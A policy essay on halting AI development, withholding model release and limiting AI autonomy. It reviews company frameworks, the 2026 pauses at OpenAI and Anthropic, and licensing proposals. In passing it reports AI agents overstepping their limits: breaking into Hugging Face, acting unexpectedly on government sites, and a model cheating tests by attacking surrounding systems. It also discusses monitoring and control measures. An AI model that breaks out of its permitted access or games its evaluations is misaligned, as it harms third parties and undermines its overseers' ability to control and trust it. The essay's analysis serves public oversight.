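# Limiting autonomy, halting development and withholding release: proportionate responses to highly capable AI

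## What the three responses are, and what makes a response proportionate

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Such models write software, answer scientific questions and, given access to other programs, work through long tasks on a computer. Some of these abilities could help a criminal break into a hospital's network, or cause damage that nobody intended. When a model looks too capable for the safeguards around it, developers and governments have three broad responses. They can stop building it (a halt), build it but keep it from some or all users (withholding release), or deploy it but require a person's approval for certain actions (a limit on autonomy).

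All three responses appear in a single passage of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2024), a four-page article in *Science*. Its 25 authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Most work at universities, including several in China. A few had ties to industry. Shai Shalev-Shwartz is chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and Gillian Hadfield advised OpenAI until 2023.

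The passage calls for "commensurate mitigations" for "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as ones that could escape human control. Commensurate mitigations are protective measures whose strictness matches the size and likelihood of the harm. The passage says that until adequate protections exist, governments must be ready to license the development of such systems, restrict their autonomy in important social roles, halt their development and deployment if worrying capabilities appear, control access to them, and require security that would keep out a hostile state's hackers.

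In the preprint *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked governments to be ready to "pause development". In the 2024 version, they changed the pause to a halt, extended it to deployment and added a restriction on autonomy. They do not call for stopping now in either version. They want governments to have the legal power and technical staff to stop a project quickly, and they want small, predictable models left largely alone.

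Because laws take time, Bengio and colleagues also ask companies to make if-then commitments in the meantime. A company promises to take a stated safety measure if one of its models reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance. Bengio and colleagues want these commitments to be detailed and open to independent scrutiny, and they want companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety and ethical use. In the *Science* version, they put the burden of proof on developers, who should have to show that their plans keep the risk acceptable, as makers of aircraft systems and medical devices do.

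### Seven points at which someone can say no

The passage leaves open when in a model's life each measure would apply. It helps to follow one model from the beginning.

A model's developer starts with pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns from very large amounts of text, images and other data. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. The computing power used is called compute, and developers count training compute in operations. Training produces a set of weights, which are the numbers the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

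Refusing to develop a model is cleanest before pre-training, because there is nothing yet to steal or misuse. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026. Developers can also stop training already under way. OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in September 2026, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The option to stop during training is worth keeping because some abilities are discovered only then, or well after deployment.

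The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets the model tasks and rewards it for completing them well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to training after pre-training and to extra compute during use. A rule that stopped only pre-training would therefore still allow one of the main sources of new capability. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, as Liu (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

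A company usually uses a finished model internally before releasing it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They expect companies to use the most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them, because a company gains more from automating its own researchers' work than from selling the system that does it. If this automation goes far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn.

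Internal use also tends to come with fewer safeguards. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts public products, which have refusal training and content filters, with in-house versions that comply with any request and may run code, launch training runs and edit experimental software. Without a public launch, outsiders may not know the model exists. Whether existing law covers internal use depends partly on the meaning of "deploy". Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed American and European legal texts and found that in most of them the word could cover more than a public or commercial release.

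The next decisions are the ones the public notices. Under restricted access, only approved users can use the model, or some of its abilities. General release makes it available to the public or to any paying customer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "deployment decision protocols" for the rules by which a company decides whether, how and under what conditions to take these steps. The last decision is whether to withdraw the model. A company can switch off a service that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

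| Decision | Response | What still exists after a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Start pre-training | Halt | All earlier models |
| Continue pre-training | Halt | Any saved, partly trained weights |
| Start or continue reinforcement learning | Halt | The pre-trained model |
| Deploy internally | Withholding | The weights, in storage |
| Give restricted access | Withholding | The weights and any internal use |
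| Release generally | Withholding | Internal use and use by approved customers |
| Keep the model available | Withholding, after the fact | The weights, and any copies already downloaded |

Halting development prevents developers from building a new or stronger model but does nothing about the models that already exist. Withholding release limits who can use an existing model, so it is only as effective as the security around the model's weights. This is presumably why Bengio et al. put protection against state hackers in the same sentence as access controls.

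The table has no separate row for limits on autonomy. Autonomy is how far a system may choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. It matters wherever a model acts, from reinforcement learning onwards, and matters most for AI agents, which are models connected to tools such as a web browser so that they can pursue a goal over many steps. A developer can limit an agent by cutting off its internet access, narrowing the files it may change, or requiring a person's approval before it does anything irreversible.

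The responses are separable, and people who favour one sometimes oppose another. A company may withhold a model but give it very wide permissions internally, or release a model generally but require approval for every step it takes. The terms people use make this harder to see. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls "stopping or pausing AI development" both "infeasible and undesirable" in the essay that announced the six-week delay to pre-training, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. That delay is itself a short halt by one company, so he seems to be rejecting a general or open-ended stop.

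### The proportionality test

"Commensurate" leaves the hard part open: how does anyone tell whether a measure matches a danger? Courts have a routine for a similar problem. When a government restricts a right for some public purpose, judges in Germany, Canada, the European Union and elsewhere ask whether the restriction is proportionate. The details vary from court to court, but once the judges accept the purpose as legitimate they ask roughly three things:

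- Does the measure serve its aim? (suitability)
- Is there a milder measure that would serve the aim as well? (necessity)
- Is the burden justified by the gain? (balance)

A court takes the questions in order. A measure that does nothing for its aim fails at once, however light it is, and the court weighs burdens against benefits only for measures that have passed the earlier questions. A stricter measure can pass the necessity question even if a milder one would work half as well, but the court can then compare the two at the balancing stage.

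The questions in this test are also relevant when a company holds back its own product, although no court applies the test to that decision. An example makes them easier to see.

### An invented model that finds software flaws

Suppose a company has finished training a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. In tests, experienced security researchers find serious flaws several times as fast with its help, while beginners gain little. The model does not attack anything by itself. The company wants to keep criminals from exploiting flaws before the owners of the software fix them.

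Halting the next training run does not serve that aim, because this model stays as capable as it was. A halt might serve a different aim, such as keeping a stronger successor from existing. A limit on autonomy does little better, because the danger comes from a skilled person with bad intentions, who will approve every step.

Withholding does serve the aim, so the next question is whether it is necessary. The mildest option is general release with a filter that refuses dangerous requests. But attackers and defenders both ask the tool to find the flaws in a program, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers also blocks the people who would fix those flaws. Restricting access to vetted security teams avoids this problem by checking the person rather than the request.

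The balance depends on numbers, which for this purpose can be made up. Over six months, say, general release would let defenders fix 400 serious flaws that they would otherwise have missed, and let attackers exploit 40. Restricted access would give 300 fixes and 5 exploited flaws, because some approved accounts fall into the wrong hands. Leaving the model in storage gives none of either. Let *w* be the number of fixes that would make up for one exploited flaw. Then:

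- general release is worth 400 − 40*w*
- restricted access is worth 300 − 5*w*
- storage is worth 0

Restricted access is better than general release when *w* is above 100/35, or about 2.9, and better than storage when *w* is below 60. So two people can disagree by a factor of 20 about how bad an exploited flaw is and still choose the same measure. The case for restricted access weakens with time. Once the approved teams have fixed most of the flaws the model can find, keeping it from everyone else protects very little, and small software projects that never got access still can't use it to find their own flaws.

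If thieves instead copy the weights and run the model without safeguards, and attackers exploit 150 flaws rather than 5, restricted access is worth 300 − 150*w*. That is better than never having trained the model only if *w* is below 2. Moving the weights into storage does not help, because thieves can take them from there too. If the company expected this, the proportionate decision was the first one on the line, to delay pre-training until the security is good enough. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind for its delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of Amodei's essay in which the main purposes are better security for the weights and better alignment, meaning that the model's behaviour matches what people intend.

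Or suppose that in testing the model sometimes breaks into outside computers without being asked to. Vetting users would no longer prevent the harm, because an honest user could trigger a break-in by accident. Limiting the model's autonomy, which was nearly useless before, becomes the obvious response.

In real cases, nobody has these figures when they have to decide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful measures, and those who wait for proof may leave people exposed. Much of the disagreement about proportionate responses is about who should bear the burden of proof. In court, a government that imposes a restriction normally has to justify it. Bengio et al. put the burden on the developer for the most capable systems. If the evidence is too thin to settle the matter, the model can be released under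 the courts' rule but not under theirs.

### Five positions and four questions

Some people want companies to bind themselves with if-then commitments before a launch is at stake. Some want an outside authority with the power to refuse, through licences, audits and speed limits. Others want an international halt, because if one company or country stops, the rest can carry on. Others would restrict what AI may do on its own, however capable it is. And some want to keep building and see delay as the greater harm.

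The choice among the three responses depends on four questions. Can anyone recognise the danger in time to act? Does withholding a model contain the danger, when weights can leak and rivals can catch up? Can anyone enforce an order to stop against a company or state unwilling to obey? How much innovation would be lost by stopping, and how much ground would be lost to competitors who continue?

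## The case for companies binding themselves in advance

An if-then commitment requires little of a company until the "if" comes true. Suppose a company promises to stop training any model that could design a new pathogen unless it can protect the model's weights from theft. Until its models can do this, the company only has to pay for some testing. People who expect such a model next year and people who never expect one can agree to the same promise, because the sceptics think they will never have to keep it. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, argued along these lines in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In one of his examples, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that ordinary users couldn't easily get that help.

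A company that commits early can also decide under less pressure. Just before a launch, staff have put months into a model, customers are waiting and a rival may be about to release something similar. Anyone who raises a problem then has to talk colleagues out of a launch that is nearly ready. With a written rule, the people who want to go ahead have to explain instead why the rule does not apply. Anthropic (2026), looking back on two and a half years of its Responsible Scaling Policy, calls this an "internal forcing function" and reports that it worked. To meet its own standard for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, the company built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It put the full set of safeguards into force in May 2025.

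Companies can write such rules faster than legislatures can. Anthropic adopted its policy in September 2023, when language models did little more than chat. Models now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks, and the company has kept revising the policy, with eight versions listed in its log up to May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Laws came later, and Anthropic says that the voluntary frameworks helped to inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, which call for frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk.

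The commitments can also spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. Amodei calls the general idea a "Race to the Top." For example, when a recruit picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He admits that the effect is stronger when Anthropic leads the field, but that leading also speeds the field up.

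Published frameworks have clearly spread, but it is harder to tell whether the willingness to stop has spread with them, because for most of this period no model had come close to a threshold that would have required stopping.

### What the companies promise about stopping

A complete if-then commitment has four parts: a test, a threshold, the safeguards required when a model crosses the threshold, and what the company will do if those safeguards are not ready. Only the last part can stop a project, and the companies differ most on it.

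The broadest promise dates from May 2024, when 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. The signers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each also promised both to halt development and to withhold release of a model if it could not bring the risk below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the commitments are voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

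OpenAI made its promise more specific in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could open up a new kind of threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

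For all three abilities, the response at Critical is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had not written that standard. It had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it built one. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized OpenAI for not yet having worked out its response to Critical capabilities and said that the document as a whole "isn't much of a commitment".

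OpenAI also left itself a way to relax the rules. It may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. A panel of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

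Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and a third version in September 2025. Its thresholds, called critical capability levels, cover risks including biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, the company must assess whether its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. For some levels of AI research ability, it must do the same before large-scale internal use. So the framework is clearer about withholding release than about halting development. Google DeepMind also recommends its security levels to the whole field, arguing that one developer's precautions achieve much less if others do not match them.

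Anthropic's original policy had the plainest rule about stopping. If the company became able to build models faster than it could protect them, it would pause training until the protections caught up. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with higher levels meaning stricter protection, and each capability threshold required a particular level. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly undefined, planning to fill them in when it knew more about the models that would need them.

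### What Anthropic took out in version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains the unilateral promise to pause. The new version instead lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to put in place whatever its competitors do and, separately, a more ambitious set that it thinks the whole industry would need.

Alongside these lists, the company set itself disclosure requirements. It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and publicly grade its own progress, although it says the goals are not "hard commitments". Every three to six months, it must also publish a Risk Report explaining how dangerous its models are, how it protects against the danger and where its safeguards fall short of what it recommends for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review these reports and publish their views.

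Anthropic gives three practical reasons for the change. Thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, so a model could come close to one without anyone being able to show that it had crossed it. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. As an example, Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, an American research institute, calls the security needed to protect model weights from the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

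The last of these matters most for halting development. If Anthropic had kept its old rule and reached a level that required safeguards it could not build, it would have had to pause until it could build them, possibly for years. Anthropic says it could have avoided this by defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but that doing so would have gone against the spirit of the policy. Anthropic does not discuss a third option, keeping the rule and pausing, in the announcement. It addresses that option in the policy itself, arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do useful safety research.

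This is a serious argument, but it depends heavily on how far ahead the pausing company is. A company with a clear lead can stop for a while and still be ahead, whereas one in third place that stops for a year may change nothing except its own position. Anthropic seems to accept this, because it keeps a conditional version of the old promise in an appendix on competitors. It says it will delay development if it believes that it has a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

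The appendix therefore still contains an if-then commitment, but the condition has changed. Under the old policy it depended only on the model, so a test could at least partly settle whether it was met. Now it also depends on the rest of the industry, and Anthropic has to judge from outside how far its rivals have got with models they have not released. Amodei makes an even looser promise, writing that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it could build AI safely, "we would stop".

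In version 3.1, which followed in April, Anthropic made explicit that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, even if the policy does not require one. But it gave up the obligation to pause, and creating that obligation was the purpose of deciding in advance.

### The critics' reply

Critics take the February change as evidence that a company will keep a promise to stop only until keeping it would hurt the company. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the main charge is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. By 24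 November the Center counted more than 1,000 signers, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

The signers do not agree on a remedy. Some are safety researchers, and others are accelerationists, who want AI built faster. The statement is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but much weaker evidence about what should replace the company's promises.

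Anthropic's own log supports the critics' more general complaint that a company can change a rule just before it applies. On 14 May 2025 the company narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect weights against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with unusual access and skill. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, since stopping a determined insider is very hard. But anyone relying on the earlier wording would have found it weakened shortly before Anthropic activated level 3 safeguards for the first time later that month.

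Still, outsiders know about the revision because Anthropic published it. In October 2024 the company also reported several small lapses under the first version of its policy, including a round of tests that it finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. These counted as lapses only because the company had written down what it would do. Anthropic responded to the late tests, however, by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six, which it said would prevent rushed work.

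A published commitment makes a company's retreat easier to notice and more embarrassing, but doesn't prevent it. Defenders of the approach can fairly reply that version 3.0 was an unusual case, because the company faced a possible stop of unknown length, and that written rules might hold up better when the stop is short. There were several short stops to examine in the second half of 2026.

### The development pauses of 2026

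OpenAI's first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. The company immediately stopped all runs of frontier models on its research computers that could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. The two-week stop in reinforcement learning was part of the same response. OpenAI disclosed this only on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), so some coverage dates the pause to August, while Condon puts it in July.

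By the time of that disclosure, OpenAI had announced a different restriction. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. A model's cyber abilities are Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction.

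On the day Axios published *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused any internal work involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, though the headline referred to the model's release. Work that met the requirements continued, as did testing. OpenAI later wrote that it had delayed parts of both Astra's development and its release. Both decisions were separate from its decision to hold back the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

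On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads had still not moved to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs continued. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

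The monitoring came with an if-then rule. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. With a clear trigger, a short deadline and a default of pausing when in doubt, the rule is more exact than anything about stopping in the *Preparedness Framework*. However, OpenAI wrote it after the break-in, so it shows the company learning from an accident rather than planning ahead.

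OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, its first model to do so, and that the safeguards were good enough to release it. It cited tests that gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests when running without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates the release to 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. At launch, OpenAI planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

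OpenAI followed its written rule in the first part of the sequence. The framework requires extra safeguards during the development of a model that OpenAI expects to become Critical, and on 7 August the company paused the work that lacked them. But the framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development once a model is Critical, until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient in the same post, four days after restarting the large run, so the duty to halt began and ended with that post.

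Outsiders would find it hard to judge whether OpenAI met the standard, because the company had published no detailed version of it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework, a job it had expected to do before any model got this far. The September post sets no pass mark for its two general requirements, which are that the safeguards robustly prevent criminals from using the model for serious attacks and that they quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

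Still, OpenAI's slowdown is the best case so far for written thresholds. The company had described a dangerous ability years before it had a model with that ability, which gave it a reason to act on an uncertain result. Axios reported that the company's framework required the slowdown. OpenAI told the public within a day, and a regulator would probably not have acted so fast.

No threshold triggered the September pause. OpenAI announced it late in the month, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on American government websites. According to Condon, the company said that it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training restarted on 1 October after 11 days. That would put the start around 20 September,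 several days before the announcement, so either OpenAI stopped some training before announcing the pause or one of these dates is wrong. The company confirmed the restart on 23 October. By then, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, and had barred internet access during frontier training.

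Condon describes both this pause and the one in July as halts to the development of OpenAI's models. But according to OpenAI, the July pause covered one stage of training for some models.

Anthropic's delay to pre-training was different again because the run had not begun. On 30 November, Amodei announced that its start had moved from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). More than 100 technical employees moved from the teams working on pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to projects such as alignment. Customers kept access to all current models. The transfer of staff may matter as much as the date, because a company may lose little time overall if it delays one run while the same people prepare the next.

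Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new model to help develop stronger ones, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Fan (2026), in *Anthropic将下一代AI模型预训练推迟至明年1月*, describes the wait as an internal trial. It applies to each new model that advances the frontier and starts when the model finishes training. Anthropic can still use older models for this work during the wait.

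This 14-day wait lengthens the development cycle by about 12% if a new model takes 120 days to build, but doubles it if AI research speeds up so much that a new model takes only 14 days. These figures are upper limits because they assume that work on the next model stops during the wait. A fixed wait is therefore a mild restriction now, but would become a strong one if recursive self-improvement greatly sped up development, provided that Anthropic kept the rule once it caused serious delays.

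| What stopped | What went on | How long | Written rule behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models, July | Other research, with limits on running code and using the internet | Two weeks | None cited |
| Astra work below the new security standard, from 7 August | Testing, and work that met the standard | Until each piece of work complied | *Preparedness Framework* |
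| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs | Until 28 August | New security and safety requirements, which OpenAI wrote during the pause |
| Training of OpenAI's latest models, September | Sale of released models | 11 days, according to Radar Digital | None cited |
| Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | Sale of current models | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | None; Amodei calls it voluntary |
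| Use of a new Anthropic model to develop its successor | The same work with older models | 14 days after training | The trial rule itself |

Only the Astra restrictions of 7 August clearly came from a commitment that a company had published before the danger appeared. This could mean the approach failed, since most of the stopping happened without it. A more generous reading is that years of writing thresholds had made stopping normal for these companies. We can't tell from the evidence which reading is right, because incidents and public pressure also pushed companies to stop. Anthropic's delay came twelve days after the critics' statement and, as Fan notes, as the Democrats were about to take back control of Congress.

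The pauses do weaken one argument for version 3.0. In February, Anthropic thought that a company that stopped alone might make the world less safe, but by November it was delaying a model alone and hoping that others would follow. These positions are compatible if the delay is short enough for Anthropic to keep its place, and six weeks probably is. But then we can learn little from the pauses of 2026 about the promise that Anthropic withdrew. That promise might have kept it from training for years while its rivals continued, and no company has yet kept a promise that demanding.

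In each case the company that stopped also decided, or will decide, when to start again. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, even when the Safety Advisory Group disagrees. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, has been able since April 2026 to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. These powers allow the trust to have the company's reasoning checked, but not to keep a training run switched off.

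## The case for outside authority: licences, audits and speed limits

People who want an outside authority think a company's leaders should not have the last word on whether to continue, even if those leaders are honest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he notes that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to go public, and he asks whether anyone should let the industry police itself.

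A company's interest and the public's can differ a lot when the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $10 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, twice the profit. But a developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion, and its shareholders gain on average from the release. The benefits to customers may justify the risk, but the developer has reason to release the model whether or not they do. Lawsuits have the same limit, because a court can't collect more than the company has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting regulation in addition to liability for this kind of harm.

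Competition adds to the problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from a game theory puzzle in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Companies can therefore all keep going even when they would all like to slow down. A rule that binds all of them harms each company less than slowing down alone. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor, but Anthropic has so far adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the gap to pressure from competitors and investors.

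Many people inside the companies also want outside help. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The first 1,134 signers included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signers, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

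The letter warns that society may need "the option to buy time" and that nobody yet has the tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole (ACS, *Superhuman AI agents are actively stealing your data*). It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. It does not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). OpenAI backed the letter as a company (statement in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). A request for tools for possible later use is easy to sign, so the letter is weak evidence for any particular law. It is better evidence that many of the people building these systems don't expect their employers to manage a slowdown alone.

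### What a licence could cover

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had set out options for outside authority three years earlier, in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper has 24 authors, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorse every claim. They argue that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that abilities spread quickly once a model exists. Regulators would therefore need safety standards and ways to see what developers are doing and make them comply. Anderljung and colleagues explore letting an authority punish developers who break the standards, or requiring developers to get a licence before deployment and "potentially" before development.

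Under a deployment licensing system, a developer may train any model but needs permission to release it widely. Similarly, drug companies can make a new compound in the laboratory but can't sell it until a regulator accepts the evidence from trials. A great advantage of licensing AI at this stage is that the regulator can test a finished model. But by then thieves may have copied the weights or an employee may have leaked them, and a refusal would stop only people willing to obey the regulator. A deployment licence also wouldn't have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.

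A development licence requires the developer to get permission before it starts training. A regulator can then insist on good security before there is a model to steal. But it has to judge a model that does not yet exist and whose abilities may surprise its own developer. In practice it would mostly judge the developer by how well it protects weights, what its previous model could do, and how big a jump it plans. Anderljung and colleagues include risk assessments before pre-training and avoiding large jumps between generations among the stricter standards that frontier models seem likely to need.

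A regulator can license each training run or release separately, much as a city issues a permit for each building, or it can license the company and supervise it from then on, as bank regulators do. Licensing the company suits AI in one respect, because developers train models almost continuously and it can be hard to say where one run ends and the next begins. But withdrawing a company's licence would shut down its whole business, so a regulator would hesitate to do it over one bad plan, and a threat to refuse a single run is more believable.

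Anderljung and colleagues worried about both overregulation and moving too slowly. They admitted that their definition of a frontier model, roughly a highly capable general model that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, was too imprecise for a law. They suggested using a very large amount of training compute as a first way to identify such models.

### Amodei's five principles

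Over the second half of 2026, Amodei's proposals moved from something like a deployment licence towards control over development. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models with aircraft and proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, but only on those four grounds.

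By September, Amodei thought the speed of development had become a danger too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in suggested a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, but that an extra year or two spent on alignment could now greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. His plan was to start by placing outside evaluators in each company, then set common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then attempt global coordination.

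In his November essay Amodei turned this into "an early outline" of American legislation, with five principles:

1. Risk assessment. A company assesses alignment, monitoring and security each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, test the models. The government can block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that presents an unacceptable risk.
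3. Embedded evaluators. Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee check whether the company's safety practices are adequate and work as described.
4. A speed limit. A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities may not help improve future frontier models until a waiting period has passed.
5. Pacing. The government blocks models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

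Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, says that auditors would stage simulated cyberattacks to see whether they could steal the weights. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's condition that decisions under the blocking power should follow a well-defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

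The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei wants to prevent recursive self-improvement that runs without human intervention or understanding. He does not object to using AI for routine parts of AI research, such as writing code to filter data, which he says companies have long done. The limit would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it substantially. He compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

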